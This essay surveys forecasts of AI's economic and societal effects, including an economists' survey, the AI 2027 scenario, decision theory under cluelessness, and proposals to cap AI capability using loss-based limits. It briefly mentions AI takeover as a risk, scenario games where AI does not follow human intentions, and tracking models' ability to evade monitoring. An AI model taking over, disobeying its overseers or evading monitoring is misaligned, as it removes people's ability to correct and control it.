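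*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 560 people on how AI would affect the American economy up to 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest studied AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers offered experts 100 dollars an hour, but only about 3% of the 4,866 they contacted finished it.

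Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and judged how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each as the closest match.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new ideas that work | Laboratories that largely run themselves and make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | AI researchers that shorten years of work to months, weeks or days |
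| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load one in any American home as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
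| Average probability from economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI had it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional. It didn't have to be widely used, because laws, customs or the work of fitting it into businesses might delay adoption.

Respondents then forecast average yearly growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both overall and under each scenario. For the overall and rapid-scenario forecasts, they also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that growth would be lower, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The table shows the medians.

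| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Low and high figures, rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The earlier forecast period ends at the start of 2030, but in the rapid scenario AI may not reach the specified abilities until the end of that year. The economists' 3.3% is therefore mostly a forecast for the years before such AI exists, while their 3.5% is for a time when it has existed for about fifteen years.

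The 3.5% median also depends on how the responses were weighted. Young and European economists were over-represented, so Karger and colleagues gave the others more weight. Without this correction the median would have been 4.0%.

Economists also disagreed with one another. Under the rapid scenario, the middle half of their best guesses for growth in 2025–2029 ran from 2.9% to 4.5%. Their pooled probabilities for 2045–2049 under the same scenario gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%.

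Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 by source. About 75% came from individual economists' uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario. Another 19% came from disagreement among economists about how a given scenario would affect growth. Only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario was likely, and the remaining 5% came from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would occur. The researchers concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about how soon it will come.

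This result arises partly because the respondents expected rapid progress to add little growth. For 2025–2029, the economists' median growth forecast was 2.0% under the slow scenario and 3.3% under the rapid one. An economist who moved 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid, roughly the distance between the lower and upper quartiles for the rapid scenario, would raise the overall forecast by less than 0.2 points. Respondents may also have imagined different machines from the same description, which the calculation would count as disagreement about economics. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but think its effect was small.

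In the rapid scenario, AI can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. The economists' other median forecasts for 2050 under this scenario include large changes, but none without precedent. The share of adults who work or look for work falls from 62.6% to 55%. The richest tenth of households own 80% of the wealth, as they last did in 1939. Unemployment is 6%. Average life satisfaction is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly below the 6.7 of 2024.

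### Why nobody's median is 30%

In some economic models, growth becomes explosive once AI can do most research and production. A common benchmark for explosive growth is 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in 20 years and grows 2.4-fold in 25 years. At 5.3%, it doubles in 13 years and grows 3.6-fold in 25. At 30%, it doubles in less than three years and grows about 700-fold in 25. No group in the survey had a median forecast close to 30%.

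Supporters of the explosive view are also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose 2024 review Karger and colleagues cite, put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Most respondents gave explosive growth a far lower probability.

The two sides seem to differ more in how they use the evidence than in what evidence they have. Philip Trammell, for example, co-wrote both the survey and an earlier review of explosive growth models. Economists in the survey most often wrote that new technologies take a long time to spread, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Those who built the explosive models reasoned mainly from what would happen if machines could do the work of inventors. The main question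 is whether the old delays would still apply. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors partly because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new ways of working, and AI systems might be able to help with such redesign.

Different readings of the scenario also explain some of the gap. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, but doesn't specify that AI improves itself or what happens in the following twenty years. It is the highest of the three categories and has no upper limit, so one respondent could have imagined AI that barely meets the description and then stops improving, while another imagined superintelligence by 2032. Because the survey didn't ask about an intelligence explosion, it doesn't show what economists expect after one.

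But this can't explain the whole gap. Cheap, reliable AI researchers and robots that can work in any factory are roughly what the models of explosive growth require. Anyone who accepted those models and read the scenario literally would expect much more than 3.5% growth by the late 2040s, unless something held back the use of AI for fifteen years.

A failure of imagination is harder to rule out. The survey prominently displayed past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. It also flagged any best guess above 30% as a possible mistake, although respondents could keep it. All four groups answered through the same kind of screen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

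Some respondents, however, did imagine upheaval. Economists mention extinction, social collapse and an economy without work in a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some of the respondents who forecast the highest growth asked whether an economy in outer space would count towards American output, or whether the United States would still exist.

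The economists' written reasons suggest that their reliance on the history of technology matters most. A follow-up could test the effect of the chart of past growth by showing it to a random half of the respondents.

### Where AI researchers stop agreeing

The people who build AI systems agree more closely, but only about the stages leading up to automated AI research. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to become very good at programming, then take over parts of AI research, and then run whole research projects without people. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but many doubted that growth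 would be explosive.

One researcher at an AI company defended the word "singularity" because it suggested an event horizon, and could not imagine what it would be like to have built something that improved itself so quickly. Another described a milestone at which AI would achieve feats that people could not understand even if it tried its best to explain them. This second researcher expected gradual change and doubted the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement.

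Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, and that researchers who talk about an intelligence explosion can look like crackpots. Sceptics added that companies have investors to impress. Believers are also more likely to join the companies, which partly explains why people inside them agree.

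The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how common each view is.

Half of the 20 participants with a clear opinion expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use. If they are right, outside forecasters could lose access to the most important evidence when they need it.

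### AI 2027

Another way to forecast is to write a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had planned to continue to human-level AI and beyond but, as he writes in his introduction to *AI 2027*, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

In April 2025 he and four co-authors continued the story in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes the next few years in detail, with figures for computing power, AI abilities and company revenue. According to the plot summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI passes the human level in the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

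AI 2027 draws on trends, expert comments and tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw the draft away and started over. They first finished an ending in which the race to build AI continues and leads to disaster. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, in which the leading company slows down.

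The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, is much less confident about the later parts of the story. Its exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer. The project's *About Us* page describes this as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most of the games end with superintelligence, but they differ in nearly everything else. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few.

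The authors therefore stop being confident at about the same stage that the interviewed researchers stop agreeing. In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said he thought the team had given the AI's goal in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and that any single goal they named would be unlikely.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, so the authors later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI but that their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median when the probabilities have a long tail. If someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and less in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is after 2029 because there is a 52% chance that the event happens after then or never.

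The authors have since revised their dates in both directions:

| Date of revision | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old one did |
| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
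| August 2026 | Measured progress is at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers is likely in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

The December change comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the April one from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on schedule. The August figures accompany Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project also admits that it got one prediction wrong. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened.

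The November revision moved the forecast dates earlier by more than any other revision. The research organisation METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these figures would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given only a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029.

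Moving a date by several years and then most of the way back within a year shows how sensitive these forecasts are to new measurements. Forecasters should make such revisions if the measurements really change. But the revisions are about when AI will reach certain abilities. Events so far can't confirm or refute the forecasts' claims about what happens after superintelligence.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

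A detailed story can persuade people without giving them any evidence. The psychologist John Carroll showed this in 1978, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the result it had imagined a higher chance than the other group did. In another experiment, people who had imagined a good season for a college football team thought it more likely to reach a major end-of-season game than people who had imagined a bad season did.

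People can judge an event less likely just because it is hard to imagine. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the vague symptoms had the opposite effect.

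Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a related error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both includes the suspension. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a cause.

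The same effect can mislead readers of a long scenario. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Extra detail may make the story easier to picture, but it can't make the story more probable. Dates and figures do make a story easier to check, because each one can turn out to be wrong. *AI 2027* could be graded in February only because it gave so many figures.

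In daily life, if something is easy to picture, that is some evidence that it is likely. People can easily picture a traffic jam because they have been in many. Nobody has been in an intelligence explosion, so how easily someone pictures one depends mostly on the films they have seen and the stories they have read. Someone who finds superintelligence easy to picture after reading *AI 2027* has no more reason to expect it than before, apart from any evidence the report provides. Difficulty picturing it is also no reason to think it unlikely.

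### Keeping score

Vinge's 1993 forecast can now be partly checked. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and four years of that range remain.

Scoring Vinge's forecast fairly requires a probability, but he gave only the word "surprised". Suppose he meant he was 90% sure of his window. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Vinge would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if he was right and 0.9² = 0.81 if he was wrong. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One result would be weak evidence about his judgement, since a guess can be right by luck.

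It is also unclear what would count as success. AI systems have already outdone expert mathematicians on some famous problems, so a generous judge might say that greater-than-human intelligence has arrived. A judge who required superintelligence would say that it hasn't, and the two might still disagree in 2031.

Forecasts about what follows superintelligence are even harder to score, because most depend on an event that hasn't happened. The economic survey has the same problem, even though its questions are precise. If the expert panel chooses the slow or moderate scenario in 2030, which the economists give an 86% chance, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn over time whose predictions were most accurate, but it will probably have to rely mainly on the overall forecasts.

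A checkable forecast about the period after superintelligence would need a clear condition, a measurable outcome, a deadline and a probability. For example:

- Condition: by the end of 2035, a panel named in advance agrees that some AI system far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.
- Outcome: the world generates at least twice as much electricity in the fifth year after the panel's decision as in the year of the decision.
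- Probability: 30%.

If the panel never agrees, the forecast lapses without a score. The forecaster should also specify what happens if the usual statistics stop. In the economic survey, respondents were to enter −100% if a growth question might become meaningless, for instance because human economic activity had ceased.

People could also test the unpredictability thesis by collecting several hundred forecasts of this kind on different subjects now and comparing them after the event with simple guesses, such as giving every listed outcome the same probability. If the forecasts did no better than the guesses, Vinge's opaque wall would have been a good description. If they did better on electricity and worse on politics, people would learn which subjects had been predictable.

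## Whether such forecasts are of use for planning

Bostrom argued that anyone who accepts the unpredictability thesis has no reason to steer towards one future after superintelligence rather than another. A government that accepted the thesis could still fund research into AI safety, but it could not have an opinion on whether the research would make the world after superintelligence better or worse.

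The argument "Nobody knows what comes next, so don't build it" relies on a forecast, because it assumes that the unknown is probably worse than the present. Someone who accepts the full thesis, that nothing beyond the singularity can be forecast, can't cite the later world as a reason to halt or to hurry. They could still have reasons based on the years before superintelligence.

### What an unwelcome conclusion proves

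Bostrom's argument can't refute the unpredictability thesis, because the need for forecasts is no evidence that they are possible. Similarly, a doctor who tells a family that no treatment will help may be right, however much the family needs one. Bostrom had separate grounds for doubting the thesis, such as the influence people will have on the values of the first superintelligences.

His argument does matter for what to do while the question is open. Suppose planning uses 1 unit of resources and returns 50 if the future is partly predictable and nothing if it isn't. Planning is then worthwhile as long as the chance of partial predictability is above 2%, so even a person who is 95% sure of the thesis should plan. The weak point is the assumption that planning returns nothing in an unpredictable world, since a sceptic would say that its effect there is unknown, not zero.

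Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, distinguished between a singularity in which people become something unknowable, one in which progress passes its fastest point, and one that is only a limit to prediction. He thought the first idea was the most dangerous because discussions of it tend to end with the claim that nobody can predict anything, just as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He added that the idea makes many people feel helpless, because they see the change as all-powerful and inevitable.

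Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. The Australian writer Damien Broderick was more worried about the practical consequences. He wrote that if people put off the analysis because the subject is frightening or silly, they may lose the chance to influence the outcome.

But a belief can end inquiry and still be true. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians rightly ended a search of about two thousand years by proving that no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. Sandberg and Hanson's complaint is fair because nobody has a comparable proof about the future, so people who stop looking are relying on a guess. However, Sandberg and Hanson's evidence that people do stop is thin, since it comes from their impressions of a small circle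 of enthusiasts.

### Not knowing which way an effect goes

Philosophers have given the sceptic a better argument, which holds even if we know a lot about the future. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life, which seems good, but the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who is born has effects of this kind. If each descendant has two children and no cousins marry, one extra person has about a million descendants in the twentieth generation. People can foresee only a tiny part of the total effects of such an act.

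Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He thought people can still have reasons to keep promises and to spare pregnant women, whatever happens two thousand years later.

Someone who doubts the value of forecasts about superintelligence can use the same reasoning. Suppose a policy is certain to bring a benefit of 100 units over the next ten years, but its effect after superintelligence arrives could be anything from a loss of a million units to a gain of a million. Knowing the ten-year benefit exactly is then little help in judging the policy. Knowing that the machines will need electricity and can't exceed the speed of light is no help either, unless it helps the planner estimate the later effect.

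In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that some unforeseeable effects can be ignored when making a decision. For example, helping an old lady across the road may delay a driver and so change which child the driver later has. That child could turn out to be a tyrant or a saint, but so could the child who would have been born otherwise. Since there is no reason to expect the difference to go one way rather than the other, the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, and the foreseeable effect on the old lady can decide the matter.

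Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population. There are arguments both that a larger population would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. These arguments are about different things, so they don't cancel out the way the tyrant and the saint do, and nobody knows how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness.

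Decisions about AI often have plausible good and bad effects that are not symmetrical. For example, a rule that slows down a careful company gives researchers more time to make its systems safe, but may also let a careless rival catch up.

A second reply is that most effects fade. This may be true of how most acts affect the value of the future, even if they permanently change who is born. The reply is least convincing for superintelligence, because if the first superintelligence has lasting goals and the power to act on them, a small difference in how people build it could matter for as long as it exists.

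A third reply is that planners can look for acts whose long-run effects have a known direction. Extinction is permanent, so preventing human extinction makes a lasting difference, and anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth having will consider that difference good. This reply doesn't work for people who expect the future to hold more misery than happiness, and it doesn't show which policies make extinction less likely.

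These replies leave the sceptic with a narrower claim than the unpredictability thesis, namely that in some decisions the considerations on each side are so different that no one can honestly estimate the balance. In those cases it seems permissible to decide on other grounds, such as the effects over the next ten years.

### How little a decision may need

Other decisions need very little knowledge. Take a measure that costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of an irreversible loss from 10% to 8%. If the loss is L units, the expected saving is

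(0.10 − 0.08) × L = 0.02L

This is more than the cost if L is greater than 50. The planner doesn't need to know what the machines will invent, who will own them or whether anyone will still work for wages. The 10% doesn't even have to be right, because a cut from 60% to 58% would be worth just as much.

The planner doesn't have to expect an intelligence explosion either. A planner who gives it a 20% chance, and thinks the measure would lower the risk of the loss in an explosion from 50% to 40%, still gets an overall cut of 2 percentage points. If the chance of an explosion is only 2%, the cut shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, and the loss has to exceed 500 units rather than 50 to justify the measure. Most people would put the loss from human extinction well above either figure.

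The result holds whatever the rest of the future looks like, as long as the measure doesn't affect it. If the measure also delays medicines worth 5 units, the total cost is 6 units, and the loss has to exceed 300 units to justify the measure.

The example fails if the planner doesn't know whether the measure reduces the risk or increases it. If the measure has a chance q of lowering the risk by two percentage points and otherwise raises it by the same amount, the expected saving is 0.02(2q − 1)L. The loss L then has to exceed 50/(2q − 1) units for the measure to be worth its cost.

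| Chance that the measure helps | Loss above which it is worth 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 60% | 250 |
| 51% | 2,500 |
| 50% or less | never |

A planner who thinks the measure is slightly more likely to help than to harm can still justify it if the stakes are high. But a planner in Greaves's position can't give q a single value. If q could be anything from 40% to 60% and the loss is 1,000 units, the measure is worth between −5 and +3 units. If the loss is a million units, the range is about −4,000 to +4,000, so higher stakes only widen the range.

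Forecasts are most useful for planning when they establish the direction of an effect. A planner would gain more from a forecast that showed whether a rule imposed on careful companies would help their rivals than from one that described daily life in 2080.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Engineers and economists often have to plan for conditions that nobody can give reliable odds for, such as the height of the sea in 2100, and they have developed several methods for doing so.

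In *robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts start with a plan rather than predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it. They test the plan on a computer against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to cope with them, and test it again. The goal is a plan that does reasonably well in nearly all the futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

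One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. The figures below are invented costs for three ways of preparing for disruption by AI.

| Plan | No disruption | Moderate disruption | Severe disruption | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Large programme now | 30 | 32 | 40 | 30 |
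| Small programme that can grow | 5 | 15 | 50 | 10 |

The small programme has the lowest maximum regret, and the analyst can recommend it without saying how likely any of the three futures is. But this result depends on which futures the analyst lists. Suppose there is a fourth, in which preparation alarms a rival country and sets off a race, with losses of 20 for doing nothing, 120 for the small programme and 150 for the large one. The small programme's maximum regret is then 100, and doing nothing becomes the best choice with 60, even though nobody has said that the fourth future is likely. The method can show that we don't know whether preparation would help or harm, but it can't resolve that uncertainty, and it doesn't protect against surprises for which people don't yet have the concepts.

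A second method is to keep options open. For example, a government might think a permanent rule has an 80% chance of being good, worth 10 units, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −30. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units. If waiting a year loses 1 unit but reveals whether the rule is good, the government can adopt it only if it is, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 units.

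Waiting loses its advantage if others are likely enough to act in the meantime. If there is a 30% chance that someone else imposes the bad rule during that year, the value of waiting falls from 7 to −4.4. This is a serious problem in an intelligence explosion, when doing nothing for a year may affect the outcome as much as a decision would.

The third method ties actions to observations instead of dates. British planners who protect London from flooding have a list of options, including higher walls and a new barrier across the Thames. They choose which to use, and when, based on how fast the measured sea level rises. They have to agree on what to do when the water reaches a given mark, but not on a forecast for 2100.

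This works because the sea rises by millimetres a year. A trigger must leave enough time to act before the danger arrives. If a dangerous ability doubles every month and the response takes six months, the trigger has to be set at 1/64 of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every week, six months contain 26 doublings, and the trigger has to be set at about one part in 67 million. The ability would probably have passed a level that low already. For very fast changes, the response has to be prepared before the trigger is reached and take only days to carry out.

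### The case for preparing now

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that nobody can foresee the details of an intelligence explosion, but still want people to start preparing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to make many important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They expect this mainly because human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems do was growing more than 500 times as fast as total human thinking when they wrote. Once AI does a large share of research, research as a whole must speed up.

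They call the resulting problems grand challenges. These include an AI takeover, a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new weapons, a rush to seize resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have.

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only the first of these matters now. They reason that if people lose control of AI, everything else is lost too, and if they keep control, AI can solve the other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of them, but give two main reasons why people can't leave all of these problems to it.

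First, some challenges arrive early. A new biological weapon, for example, might need only AI that is good at biology, so it could be in use before any trustworthy superintelligence exists to defend against it.

Second, some chances to act disappear early, such as the chance to agree to share power. Before an intelligence explosion, no country or company can be sure of winning, so each has a reason to accept terms that protect the losers. Afterwards the winner has no such reason, even with excellent advice from a superintelligence. Early rules can also set precedents, and slow institutions need a long head start. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in a footnote that American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

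By this reasoning, people can leave a problem to later AI if it arises late, if solving it mainly requires working something out, and if nothing makes the solution impossible in the meantime. They can leave it to later AI to work out how to build a planet-sized telescope, but not to decide who may take the material for it, because the first to arrive might settle that question by taking the material.

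Haste would also change the decisions. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later thought that if the group had been given only 24 hours to decide, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse list six things that people can do today. Each of them could also backfire.

| What people can do now | How it could go wrong |
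|---|---|
| Spread data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries, and keep access to the best AI open to many | More parties can build something dangerous, and more have to agree before anyone can pause |
| See that the people with most power over AI are responsible, competent and accountable | Whoever judges their competence gains power too |
| Build AI tools that help groups find out facts, make deals and take decisions | A fault in a widely used tool misleads everybody at once |
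| Remove obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI | Governments may come to rely on advice they can't check |
| Start designing rules for digital minds and for property in space | Rules based on today's concepts may be wrong and hard to repeal |
| Improve understanding of the intelligence explosion | Alarm may start a race |

The second column shows that cluelessness is a practical problem for their programme. The problem is worst for the first measure, because spreading computing power makes a dictatorship less likely but a pause more difficult, and nobody knows which effect matters more. It is mildest for better decision-making tools, which would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, and which people could improve or withdraw if they worked badly.

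If early rules set lasting precedents, early mistakes will last too, and people will make more of them the less they understand. This is a reason to give early rules an expiry date. A treaty on property in space could lapse after fifteen years unless its members renewed it, which would prevent an unregulated rush to claim property without binding the next century to rules written in 2026.

Another objection is that preparation competes with research into controlling AI. If people have a 50% chance of losing control, work that is useful only if they keep it loses half its expected value. But that work still has value, and a lawyer who studies the status of digital minds would probably not have become an AI safety researcher instead. The objection is stronger for money and politicians' attention, which are easier to move from one problem to the other.

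### A limit that keeps the future foreseeable

All these plans take the prediction horizon as given. Sam Altman suggested in December 2026 that policy could keep it from getting closer. He wanted to stop models from becoming too much smarter than people, so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future", as Sanders quotes him. He added that things people can't understand may also be harder to control. According to Stanciuc, Altman called this a regretful conclusion for a natural-born accelerationist.

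Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made the proposal a week earlier in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the second, developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold, so the plan has triggers, like the one for the Thames.

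A trigger has to be based on something measurable. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity as a candidate in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If it gives probability p to the fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely fragments.

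According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on a private collection of computer code was about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, next discusses the range from 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI has reached a definite milestone.

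Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes considers evolving limits a fancy way of having no limits. That criticism is fair until somebody names a milestone that outsiders can check, but it would be too harsh if each step depended on one.

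Loss also has problems as a measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports from the same article that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

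This gives some support to the more basic objection in Brock's *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If two reasonable measures put GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, "smarter" has no single meaning even for two models from one company. Saying how far a model is ahead of people is harder still, because people have no perplexity score on OpenAI's private code. But a limit doesn't need a perfect scale, just as speed limits for lorries work although speed is only one of the things that make a lorry dangerous.

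Companies would also have a reason to manipulate a model's loss. Kaplan fears that they could make it look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Researchers value loss partly because they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Once loss determines which models a company may build, manipulation would help companies evade the limits, and it may also make loss unreliable as a guide, so that people would lose one of their few forecasting tools.

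If the rules limit only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because flawed training tasks can teach a model bad behaviour. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and progress might then jump when the limit moved. Kaplan proposes tracking other measures besides loss, including the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

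Even if everybody obeyed a limit on AI, the future might still be unpredictable, because people already misjudge systems that are below any proposed limit. In the interview translated in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI's own intuitions about what its newest models can do are often wrong. He adds that it would be hard to find an expert who had expected, at the start of 2026, what AI would do in mathematics by the end of the year.

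A limit on how smart each model is also doesn't restrict how many copies run or how fast they work. A million copies of a permitted model could still make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. Altman seems to see this, since he also asks for limits on the speed of self-improvement. The pace of progress matters more for foresight than how smart each model is. If people can foresee 20 years of progress at today's pace, they could still foresee ten years ahead under a rule that held progress to twice that pace.

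Publishing more information could help even without a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have now released their loss curves, so outsiders can check forecasts of pretraining against actual results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies release a model to the public before they train further, so that people meet each new ability before the next one arrives. When his interviewers asked about this proposal, Altman agreed with the aim but thought that common limits on speed and extent mattered more.

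Altman doesn't want the limit to be permanent. He expects people to become smarter, either because machines explain things to them better or through advances in biology and links between brains and computers, and the limit could then rise with them. That makes a limit less risky to try, since companies could lift it if it turned out to be a mistake, though patients would have waited longer for any treatment it delayed. Setting the limit in time would be harder. Developers would have to stop at a level where people can still predict what AI will do, but Altman himself says they tend to find out what a model can do only after they have built it.
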